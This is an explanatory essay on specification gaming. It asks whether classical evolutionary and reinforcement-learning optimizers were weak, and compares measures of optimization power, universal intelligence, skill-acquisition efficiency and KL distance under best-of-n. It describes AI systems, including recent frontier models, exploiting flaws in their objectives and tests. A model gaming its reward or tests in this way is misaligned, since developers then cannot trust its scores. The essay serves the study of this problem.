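# Were classical optimizers weak? Narrow search power, general capability and the finding of exploits

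## The claim that classical optimizers were weak

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly on a stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. The best-known early cases come from evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, which computer scientists have used to design robots, repair programs and play video games. Both are optimizers in the broad sense that they repeatedly produce candidates and favour the ones that score higher. Neither had anything like a general understanding of the world. Whether that makes the cases mere curiosities, produced by weak optimizers in buggy environments, depends a good deal on what "weak" means.

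### How the two methods work

An evolutionary algorithm imitates breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes its ingredients as replication, variation and selection, none of which requires a living thing. The program starts with a population of candidates, each stored as a data structure called its genome, which might hold the settings of a controller for a legged robot. It runs every candidate and scores it with a fitness function, a formula the researcher writes to stand for the goal. For a walking robot, the formula might return the distance covered before a fall. This score is the only thing in the process that represents the researcher's purpose. The program then copies the high scorers, changes the copies slightly at random or mixes parts of two parents, and runs the new generation. Most changes do harm, but a few raise the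 score, and the program copies those again. After many generations, the population may contain a design that nobody wrote or expected.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single candidate instead of breeding many. The candidate is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. At each step the agent (the policy together with whatever body it controls) receives a description of its surroundings and outputs an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training searches for the policy settings θ that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

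J(θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the ways an attempt can unfold, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Algorithms differ in how they search for a high J. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) uses an algorithm with two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. Training resembles evolution in that variation is random and what persists depends on a score. The program adds random noise to the policy's actions, so that the agent tries things it would not otherwise do, and stores what happened. It then corrects the estimates using the rewards received and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

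### The robot that flipped the brick

Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Training optimized a proxy objective, in this case a reward function. The simplest version gave a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else, which is about as close to the intended goal as a formula can come. It failed because random movements almost never produce a stack, so the agent had nothing to learn from.

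The researchers therefore added rewards for partial progress. Their published scheme gives the agent 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for getting that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the finished stack, with smoothly rising amounts in between. Popov and colleagues mention, in a single sentence, several failures along the way. In one, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have cut off the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In another, the agent flipped the brick over, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

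The flip became famous three years later, when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, opened with it. According to the post, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. Turning the brick over was far easier than gripping it, lifting it and lining it up with another brick, and it also raised the score. The flip is an exploit, a behaviour that scores highly because of a flaw in the objective, the simulator or the test.

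With a better reward function, the same method learned the intended task, stacking the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues treat the flip only as a mistake in reward design and a reason for "great care".

### How anecdotes became evidence about AI risk

Researchers in evolutionary computation had for years traded many stories about experiments that had gone wrong, usually as jokes. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 accounts of work by more than 50 researchers. They suspect that digital evolution most often surprises people because experimenters select for something other than what they meant to. They say this happens because a loophole in a simple numerical measure is often easier to reach than the outcome the measure stands for.

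Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind post's lead author, published a list of specification gaming examples on her blog in April 2018. It merged several existing lists and included contributions from other researchers. By April 2020 it had about 60 examples, from both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. It had more than 70 by the time Hadshar (2023) wrote the survey *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* for the research group AI Impacts.

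The argument from these lists to AI risk is roughly that if designers regularly fail to write down what they want, and optimizers regularly find the difference, then a powerful system with a slightly wrong objective might pursue it to a disastrous end. In a 2016 passage that Hadshar quotes, Dario Amodei and colleagues argued that the spread of cases over so many domains points to a deep and general problem, which they expected to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. The breadth of the lists matters because any single loophole looks like carelessness in hindsight, but carelessness is a less plausible explanation for dozens of them in unrelated projects by competent people.

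Although these collections are broad, they can't show how often an optimizer with a flawed objective ends up exploiting it, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and Krakovna's list admits only cases of gaming. Hadshar finds strong evidence that specification gaming happens, but considers the evidence that it could become extreme enough to threaten humanity unsettled. She notes that most of the clear examples come from toy environments and that none had been catastrophic. There were also cases in deployed systems, including a healthcare screening algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because more money had been spent on the white patients. Several of the six AI risk researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed said that empirical findings were only a small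 part of their reasons for concern and that conceptual arguments carried more weight.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still begins with the classical cases before turning to the language models of 2026.

### The skeptical reading

Several authors have made parts of the case for setting the old examples aside. METR, an organization that tests AI models, wrote in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a "capability limitation" seemed able to explain the historical cases, because the systems did not understand well what their designers intended. In its example, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was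 gaming anything. The online essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes past exploits as "usually accidents" of non-general systems, either simple or slow to learn. Rogero likewise writes that simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident".

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) observe that the simplest failures, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in the simulation to move in physically impossible ways, usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system. They call such failures a challenge for engineers and less relevant to high-level decision-makers.

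None of these authors argues that the classical cases are therefore uninformative about capable systems. METR and Rogero bring up the old cases to contrast them with newer models that seem to know better and exploit their tests anyway. Rudner and Toner set simulator bugs aside because they think subtler errors, such as a recommendation system that maximizes engagement by serving extremist content, are worse. The full skeptical argument is thus a reconstruction from their pieces:

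1. The optimizers behind the classical cases were weak.
2. The environments were buggy. The exploits went through errors in a simulator, a game or a careless reward function.
3. The behaviour of a weak optimizer in a buggy environment is a poor guide to the behaviour of a capable system in a well-built one.
4. So the classical cases are little evidence about capable systems in well-built settings.

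The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which a skeptic could defend in two ways that are in tension. The first is that the optimizer was at fault. An agent with no notion of its designers' purpose will miss that purpose whenever the score allows it, while a system that understood the purpose might be expected to serve it. If so, exploits should become rarer as systems come to understand their instructions, even if the scoring stays sloppy. The second is that the environment was at fault, because a flaw that even a crude search could find must have been enormous, and competent engineers would have fixed it. In that case, exploits should become rarer as engineers improve the scoring, however little the systems understand.

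### The objection about simulator bugs and DeepMind's answer

Krakovna and colleagues raise a version of the complaint about environments in their 2020 DeepMind post. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They concede that such cases may seem amusing but irrelevant to agents in the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs".

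They answer that the bug reflects a deeper problem, which they call a failure of abstraction. The designers assumed something false about the simulator's physics, and the agent's behaviour came to depend on the difference between what they assumed and how the simulator worked. The same mistake can happen in real settings. The post imagines a system that optimizes road traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently clever agent might find one. Designers may make such an assumption deliberately, but more likely the detail never crossed their minds. More complex tasks have more such details.

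This is an argument by analogy, and the traffic system is hypothetical. But it shows a problem with premise 2, because the word "buggy" covers very different things. In the Lego case, the flaw was in the reward calculation. The simulated physics was fine, since a real brick flipped over on a real table would also have its bottom face on top. The published reward scheme still assumes that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the robot's grip, and that assumption is safe only if the code measures height from a sensible point on the brick. A skeptic who wants to exclude the Lego case therefore has to define a well-built setting as one with both a sound simulator and a sound objective. Engineers can test a simulator against physics, but it is much harder to test an objective against everything its designers meant. If "well-built" simply means that no exploit exists, the argument is true by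 definition and therefore useless.

Krakovna and colleagues also argue in their post that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designers wanted. They note that someone who is only developing algorithms has reason to welcome an exploit, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to satisfy an objective. They put the flipped brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which startled human experts, and they know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise. The post offers no experiment on whether better algorithms exploit more. If they do, the weakness of the classical optimizers would be a reason to think the old cases understate the problem.

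### Three things "weak" can mean

A critic who calls an optimizer weak may be talking about its general capability, its search power or its search budget. General capability is the ability to reach goals across many unfamiliar domains with modest resources. Search power is how rare a result the optimizer can reach within a single domain, compared with random choice. The search budget is the number of candidates, training steps or hours of computing that a run uses.

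The Lego agent shows that a system with almost no general capability can still search effectively. It learned one task, using joint angles, velocities and the positions of two bricks. It also needed relatively little training. Popov and colleagues used fewer than 10 million steps of experience for the full task, which they equate to less than ten hours on 16 robots, at a time when simulated experiments could run to hundreds of millions of steps. Random movement practically never stacks the bricks, but the trained policies did it nearly every time, within seven and a half seconds. The researchers helped by giving partial rewards for intermediate steps, but a process that reliably finds so rare a result is not weak in any obvious sense.

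The skeptical argument fails if "weak" changes meaning partway through. The boat agent knew nothing about boats, which is evidence that it lacked general capability. It doesn't follow that the agent lacked search power, which the argument must assume to conclude that it could find only flaws that hardly matter.

If "weak" means low general capability throughout the argument, premise 1 is easy to grant, and METR's remarks about CoastRunners support it directly. Premise 3 then needs a link between general capability and exploits. General capability could matter for avoiding exploits, because an agent with no concept of the intended goal cannot reject an exploit for violating that goal. It could also matter for finding exploits, if finding one requires such a concept. The skeptic has to say which link premise 3 relies on.

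If "weak" means low search power, Premise 1 is a claim about how well each system searched its own domain. The evidence for it would be poor results in that domain, compared with chance or with what the designers could produce by hand. A list of information the optimizer lacked would not support it.

A small budget is the easiest weakness to establish, because one can count steps or hours, and the easiest to fix, because one can add more. If this is the weakness meant, premise 3 would have to mean that a longer run of the same search would have led away from the exploit. That is conceivable for the flipped brick, because the published reward scheme valued a finished stack at four times as much as a grasp. An agent that kept exploring might eventually have found stacking and switched to it. But if the exploit is the highest-scoring behaviour available, a longer search cannot find one that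 scores higher.

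## Ways to measure an optimizer's strength

Search power, unlike general capability, has a simple measure, at least on paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. Take the outcome the optimizer reached, count all the outcomes at least as good, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. The smaller this share, the smaller the target the optimizer hit. For serious problems the share is absurdly small, so Yudkowsky takes the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and expresses the result in bits:

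optimization power = log₂ (1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If an optimizer reaches the second-best of eight outcomes, the share of outcomes at least that good is 2 in 8, which is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million result is about 19.9 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such formulas on the forum LessWrong, replaces the counting with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the optimizer did nothing. The share then becomes the probability of doing at least this well by default.

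When an optimizer has a flawed objective, the same result can rank near the top by that proxy objective and near the bottom by what its designers had in mind, as with the upside-down Lego brick. The choice of ranking therefore matters a great deal for specification gaming. Yudkowsky's measure uses the optimizer's own ranking. An observer has to infer that ranking from behaviour for a person or an animal, but for an evolutionary algorithm it is in the code, as the fitness function. Anyone who calls such an algorithm weak because its designs were useless is judging it by the designers' intended goal instead of the fitness function they gave it.

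Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. Researchers can sometimes estimate a rough lower bound, though. If a researcher tries a million random controllers for a walking robot and none scores as high as the evolved one, the evolved controller is very probably worth at least 18 bits.

### Why a strong searcher can look stupid

People naturally judge results against what is in effect a baseline of human common sense, rather than against random chance. Yudkowsky points out that some solutions come to a person without noticeable effort, so they seem probable and finding them seems like no achievement, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never find them. A program that falls short of this baseline looks "dumber than a village idiot", and Yudkowsky thought this was much of what people had in mind when they said that AI had made no progress. He didn't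 think it was all an illusion, because the algorithms of 2008 did entirely lack some abilities.

The same habit affects how people read the classical cases. Everyone who hears about the flipped brick knows that the arm should have picked it up, so they give the optimizer no credit for the joint control needed to flip it. The relevant measure of search power is how often an arm moving at random would have earned as much reward, which nobody can tell from how silly the result looks. Similarly, an exploit seems obvious once someone has explained it, so people are tempted to conclude that any search would have found it.

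Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Intelligence therefore also requires efficiency and range. To measure efficiency, *Optimization* suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, which include memory and processor speed, or counting how much earlier design work the system needed. Natural selection is his main example of an optimizer that is very powerful but very unintelligent. He calls it stupid by this standard because it used far more time and material than human engineers do, even though they could not build a butterfly.

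Some definitions of intelligence don't require ability across many domains. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. A fast evolutionary algorithm confined to one problem could meet that definition.

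### What the bits leave out

Yudkowsky's readers began objecting at once, and the argument went on for years. One complaint was that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A commenter on *Optimization* wrote that if you ignore the resources a search uses, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which cannot miss the top possibility because it tries them all.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong responded to this complaint in the discussion of his post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He argued that the measure reflects resource use indirectly if it scores a whole physical system, including its code, hardware, power supply and available time. If someone is going to destroy the machine in a year, an exhaustive search that needs longer will produce nothing and score zero. His critic replied that someone must then specify the limits, since ten minutes of exhaustive search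 and ten years of it would get different scores. Armstrong accepted that the measure fails for an algorithm in the abstract. This matters little for the classical cases, because each involves a particular program on a particular computer.

Other readers objected that the score depends more on the size of the search space than on anything the optimizer does. One reply to *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of finding the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. The task is about equally hard whether the candidates are all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten gigabytes. But the winning program is a far smaller share of the larger space, which by simple counting adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

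Another reader compared two tasks that both involve searching the strings of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the string must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but writing the song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a person thinks of the short program without effort. The first task is harder for a searcher that knows nothing about the task and submits random strings to a tester that reports only whether each one qualifies.

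His reply is correct, and it also shows how little we can learn about the search itself from the figure. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a subtraction problem and a hard logical puzzle can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator then scores as many bits as a program that solves the puzzle. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, said that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems less impressive than finding the highest peak in a mountain range, though both climbers may end up at equally rare points. He suggested averaging an optimizer's score over a class of landscapes.

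Armstrong worried instead that the bits measure how hard a solution is to hit by chance but not how good it is. He wrote that an AI is "not one to fear" if its plan is ten thousand bits rarer than the human plan but only slightly better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found no working version of the obvious fix, which is to use outcomes' numerical values instead of only their ranking. One candidate measures each outcome's value relative to the worst possible outcome, so adding a catastrophe with zero probability to the list of outcomes pushes any optimizer's score towards zero.

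The choice of default distribution is also a problem. A commenter on that review imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores enormously more bits. The difference comes from the circumstances, yet the measure credits it to whoever pressed the button. In the classical cases, the researcher supplies a good part of the circumstances, such as the way a genome encodes a robot's body. A fair default for an evolved controller is therefore a random genome in the same encoding, so that the algorithm doesn't get credit for its designer's choices.

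Given these objections, a brick-stacking policy can't be compared with a chess program in bits, and a high score doesn't show that a search was clever. The measure still works for comparisons within one space, under one ranking and one default, which is enough to test whether an optimizer was weak at its own task.

### Power and effort

Distinguishing power from effort resolves much of the disagreement over trials. A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described power as what an outsider observes when a mind affects the world, regardless of how the mind works inside. In the commenter's account, effort is the resources the search uses, roughly the number of rounds times the resources used in each, and it depends entirely on the search method. The search budget is therefore a measure of effort.

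Search pressure is how strongly a run selects for a high score. It is also useful to separate this from effort, although the commenter treats the two as the same. Two programs that each generate a million designs use the same budget, but one that picks a design at random exerts no search pressure, because the score plays no part in the choice, while one that keeps only the best design exerts a lot. The budget limits how much pressure a run can exert.

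Another commenter noticed an ambiguity between what a system did on one occasion and what it can do in general. Suppose a puzzle has eight equally likely states, one of which is solved. A machine that always solves it scores 3 bits. If it solves a second such puzzle, the total is 6 bits, though the machine is no stronger. The commenter proposed averaging over the system's expected results, so that neither repetition nor a lucky run inflates its measured power. Anecdotes chosen because they are surprising need the same correction.

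### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to measure range comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists who both later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed dozens of definitions and distilled them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which sends back observations and rewards, and its score is a weighted sum over environments:

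Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. An agent that relies on this principle should then do well on average.

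A specialist scores low on this measure however good it is at its specialty. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V is very high for chess and low for practically everything else. If the rules of chess took 500 bits to describe, for example, perfect play would add at most 2^(−500) to the total, while a trivial game with a 20-bit description would have a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment.

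An evolved walking controller would do as badly as Deep Blue, for the same reason. The evolutionary algorithm that produced it might do better. If it could try out candidates in an unfamiliar environment, it would find behavior that earns reward in many simple cases, much like the table learner. But it would collect little reward while it tested bad candidates, and the formula counts reward from the start. How much universal intelligence a classical optimizer has therefore depends partly on whether one scores the search or what it produced.

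No program can exactly compute the Kolmogorov complexity used in the formula, so Legg and Veness (2011) had to design an approximation for the practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The length of a description also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language, and changing it can change how the agents rank. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for reasonable choices. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

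Legg and Hutter also leave out how much computation an optimizer uses, whereas Yudkowsky takes it into account. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. On their view, an optimizer is weaker if it is narrow, but not if it relies on brute force.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a program any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He describes a program that only stores situations with a good action for each and, in a new situation, takes the action stored for the nearest match. With enough stored examples, it could master any video game. He also gives the real example of OpenAI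 Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified notation his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD ÷ (priors + experience) ]

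Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that leads to that level, and P(C) is its probability. Priors are the relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the fraction of the solution, from 0 to 1, that is still missing given the system's initial state and the simplest program that did best in training.

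If the best behaviour in training is also good enough in the final test, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. This is the case for many classical optimizers. For example, if an evolutionary algorithm breeds a controller in one simulator and researchers test it in the same simulator under the same conditions, the algorithm scores zero, however rare the design. Where conditions do vary, the denominator still lowers the optimizer's score, because people supplied the encoding and the scoring method as priors and the search needed a great many trials.

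Chollet's scheme also distinguishes the finished controller, a "skill program", from the process that generated it, the "intelligent system". However skilled the controller is, only the process can count as intelligent, and only if it can also generate highly skilled programs for tasks that neither it nor its developers knew in advance.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can be strong only relative to some set of problems. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale and wants that set to be the tasks that matter to humans. Human ability has limits too. People are good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer rules, which builds the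 route by always adding the farthest point. A narrow rule can therefore search better in a given domain than someone with much broader abilities.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, applies a version of Chollet's idea. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the AI takes and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. A searcher that completed every level by trial and error, but took a thousand times as many actions as the baseline, would score 0.0001%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this family of tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general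 intelligence. Whether or not that is right, the tests reveal very little about how good a design a search can reach when trials are easy to run, because extra trials lower the score so sharply.

Chollet writes that once someone has fixed an objective, the process of developing a solution tends to take every available shortcut. He says this holds for both gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks) and human researchers. If he is right, taking shortcuts doesn't distinguish unintelligent optimizers from intelligent ones.

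### Best-of-n and KL distance

Best-of-n sampling is so simple that we can calculate exactly how far it has shifted a system's behaviour, which few optimizers allow. The system produces n candidates, a scorer rates them, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it alongside reinforcement learning to study what happens when language models are optimized against a flawed score.

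Their yardstick is KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it began:

KL = E[ ln ( p(y) ÷ p₀(y) ) ]

Here y is an output of the optimized system, p₀(y) and p(y) are its probabilities before and after optimization, and E is the average over the optimized system's outputs. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An output that optimization has made a hundred times as likely contributes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the average.

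For best-of-n the result takes a few lines. Give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the original outputs that score below it. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. For a draw at rank u to be the best of n, the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it, so the best draw has density n·u^(n−1). The KL distance is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n. Hence:

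KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact when candidates never tie and an upper bound in general. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits the bound to Beirami and colleagues. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. Yudkowsky's measure grows just as slowly. The best of 1,000 draws is typically about a one-in-a-thousand result, or 10 bits, and the best of 60,000 is worth about 16. Taking 60 times as many draws adds only 6 bits. Pure sampling soon needs a very large number of draws, so methods that build on their earlier successes can reach results that sampling never will.

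KL distance doesn't provide a common scale for comparing evolution, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. Best-of-n stays close to the original system, and its distance grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the policy produced by the previous step, and the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score.

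KL distance counts every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose a system gives the highest-scoring answer once in a thousand attempts. Making it give that answer every time takes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Now suppose training instead makes the system open every reply with a greeting that it used to produce once in a million replies. That takes 13.8 nats, but doesn't improve the score if greetings don't affect it. Evolution produces a lot of change of this kind, because a population can settle on genetic details that don't affect fitness.

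Wahi adds that distance alone cannot rank methods by their exposure to a scorer's mistakes. A method may move a system's outputs far in a direction where the scorer is accurate, while a small shift can concentrate them on a nearby exploit. Wahi also distinguishes the behaviours a method could represent from those a particular search will find. Within one method, KL distance is still a good measure of how far optimization has gone.

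### One design, three searchers

The measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a machine part has 20 yes-or-no features, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible designs, and exactly one is best. A test rig shows how many of a design's 20 features match the best one.

Random search tries designs blindly and needs about a million tests on average. Hill climbing starts from a random design, switches one feature at a time, and keeps the change if the score rises. It finds the best design in at most 21 tests. An engineer who understands the part works out most of the design on paper and builds, say, three prototypes. All three methods reach the same one-in-a-million design, so each exerts 20 bits of optimization power. Per test, random search gains 0.00002 bits, hill climbing about 1, and the engineer nearly 7.

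The ranking by resources used depends on which resources are counted. The engineer needed years of education, while the hill climber needed none. And if the rig is a simulator that runs 20,000 tests a second, random search finishes in under a minute on average, well before the engineer has built anything.

If the rig is changed to show only pass or fail, random search does no worse than before. Hill climbing almost always fails, because switching a single feature makes no visible difference unless the design is already one step from perfect. The engineer still needs only a few prototypes, because her knowledge of the part did not come from the rig. If the next job is a pump or a bridge, she can start once she has read the brief, but both programs first need someone to write a new encoding and a new score.

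The classical optimizers resemble the hill climber. They had a score with a slope to follow, which researchers had often shaped for the purpose, and they could run many trials using few resources for each. Under those conditions, they could match or beat a person at one task while having almost none of the person's range. Such a system is weak on most of the measures below, but the skeptical argument depends on its being weak on the first.

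| Measure | What it counts | Is a typical classical optimizer weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power in bits, by the proxy objective | Rarity of the result within one domain | Often not, if random candidates almost never score as high |
| Optimization power in bits, by the intended goal | Rarity of the result as the designers would rank it | Yes when it games the objective, otherwise often not |
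| Power divided by resources (*Optimization*) | Economy of the search | Usually yes in trials beside an expert, no beside random search |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Reward across all computable environments, weighted towards simple ones | Yes for the finished controller, less clearly for the search algorithm |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | New skill gained per unit of prior knowledge and experience | Yes, and the score is zero if test and training conditions match |
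| Action efficiency (*ARC-AGI-3*) | Actions needed compared with a human baseline | Yes, if it relies on many trials |
| KL distance (Gao and colleagues) | Change in the distribution of outputs | No verdict, because the figure is not comparable across methods |

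## How search without understanding finds flaws, and where it fails

An optimizer can exploit a flaw in its objective without representing the flaw. Each candidate's proxy score is its real merit plus an error, the amount by which the scorer overrates or underrates it. A program that keeps the top scorers compares only the totals, so the survivors tend to have more merit than the average candidate but also more error in their favour. Wahi argues that, in language models too, just keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to concentrate probability on the scorer's mistakes.

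The errors do have to differ between candidates. If a scorer overrates everything by the same five points, the ranking stays the same and selection does no harm. Wahi uses a small invented case to show what happens when they differ. A system can produce five outputs:

| Output | Chance in one draw | Real quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
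| d | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

The program only compares scores, which are roughly accurate for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. A single draw has an average quality of 0.31. Picking the highest-scoring of 8 draws raises this to 0.68, mainly because c displaces a and b. With 100 draws, the winner is d or e 98% of the time, and average quality drops to 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection. With 1,000 draws, it drops to about 0.10 because e nearly always wins.

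Wahi then swaps in a scorer that rates the worthless but common output *a* at 0.9. With this scorer, quality falls as soon as a second output is drawn. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways real quality can change as best-of-n or a similar method selects harder. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. So selecting harder with a flawed scorer doesn't always lower quality. The effect depends on which candidates the scorer overrates and how often they turn up.

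### The most common high scorer comes first

If a fraction p of all candidates are exploits, the chance that n random draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose exploits make up 1 in 1,000 candidates and intended solutions 1 in 1,000,000. A thousand draws will then include an exploit about 63% of the time and an intended solution about 0.1% of the time. A program that stops at the first high score will stop at an exploit in 999 cases out of 1,000. A program needs a million draws for a 63% chance of finding an intended solution, and those draws will also include about a thousand exploits. It will then select the intended solution only if that solution outscores all of them.

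If the frequencies are reversed, a thousand draws will probably include an intended solution and almost certainly no exploit, so a test of that length would give no warning. Ten million draws will almost certainly include an exploit, and the search will select it if it scores higher than the intended solutions.

Blind search on a modest budget finds only flaws that are fairly common among its candidates, so the skeptic is in one sense right that a flaw must be enormous if a crude search can find it. But engineers consider sensible designs rather than random ones, and an exploit that one random design in a thousand uses may not appear in any design an engineer would think of.

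### Robots that spun towards the light

A robot experiment shows how much the make-up of the search space can matter. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and its task was to reach the lamp from anywhere in the pen. A neural network set the wheel speeds, and its only information was which sensor was receiving more light. The network had four adjustable weights with 16 possible values each, or 65,536 settings in all.

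The robots evolved without a central program. A robot gained virtual energy whenever it reached the lamp. The more energy it had, the more often it broadcast one of its weights, sometimes slightly altered, to nearby robots, and the less likely it was to accept a weight from another robot. Weights that brought robots to the lamp therefore spread.

For comparison, the researchers tuned a controller by hand, using a design from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*. It steered the robot left when the left sensor was brighter and right otherwise. Many of the evolved populations instead produced robots that always turned in one direction and reached the lamp in loops, tightening or loosening the circle according to the light. On average, the evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.935 that evolution did better,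 so the safer conclusion is that the evolved controllers were at least as good.

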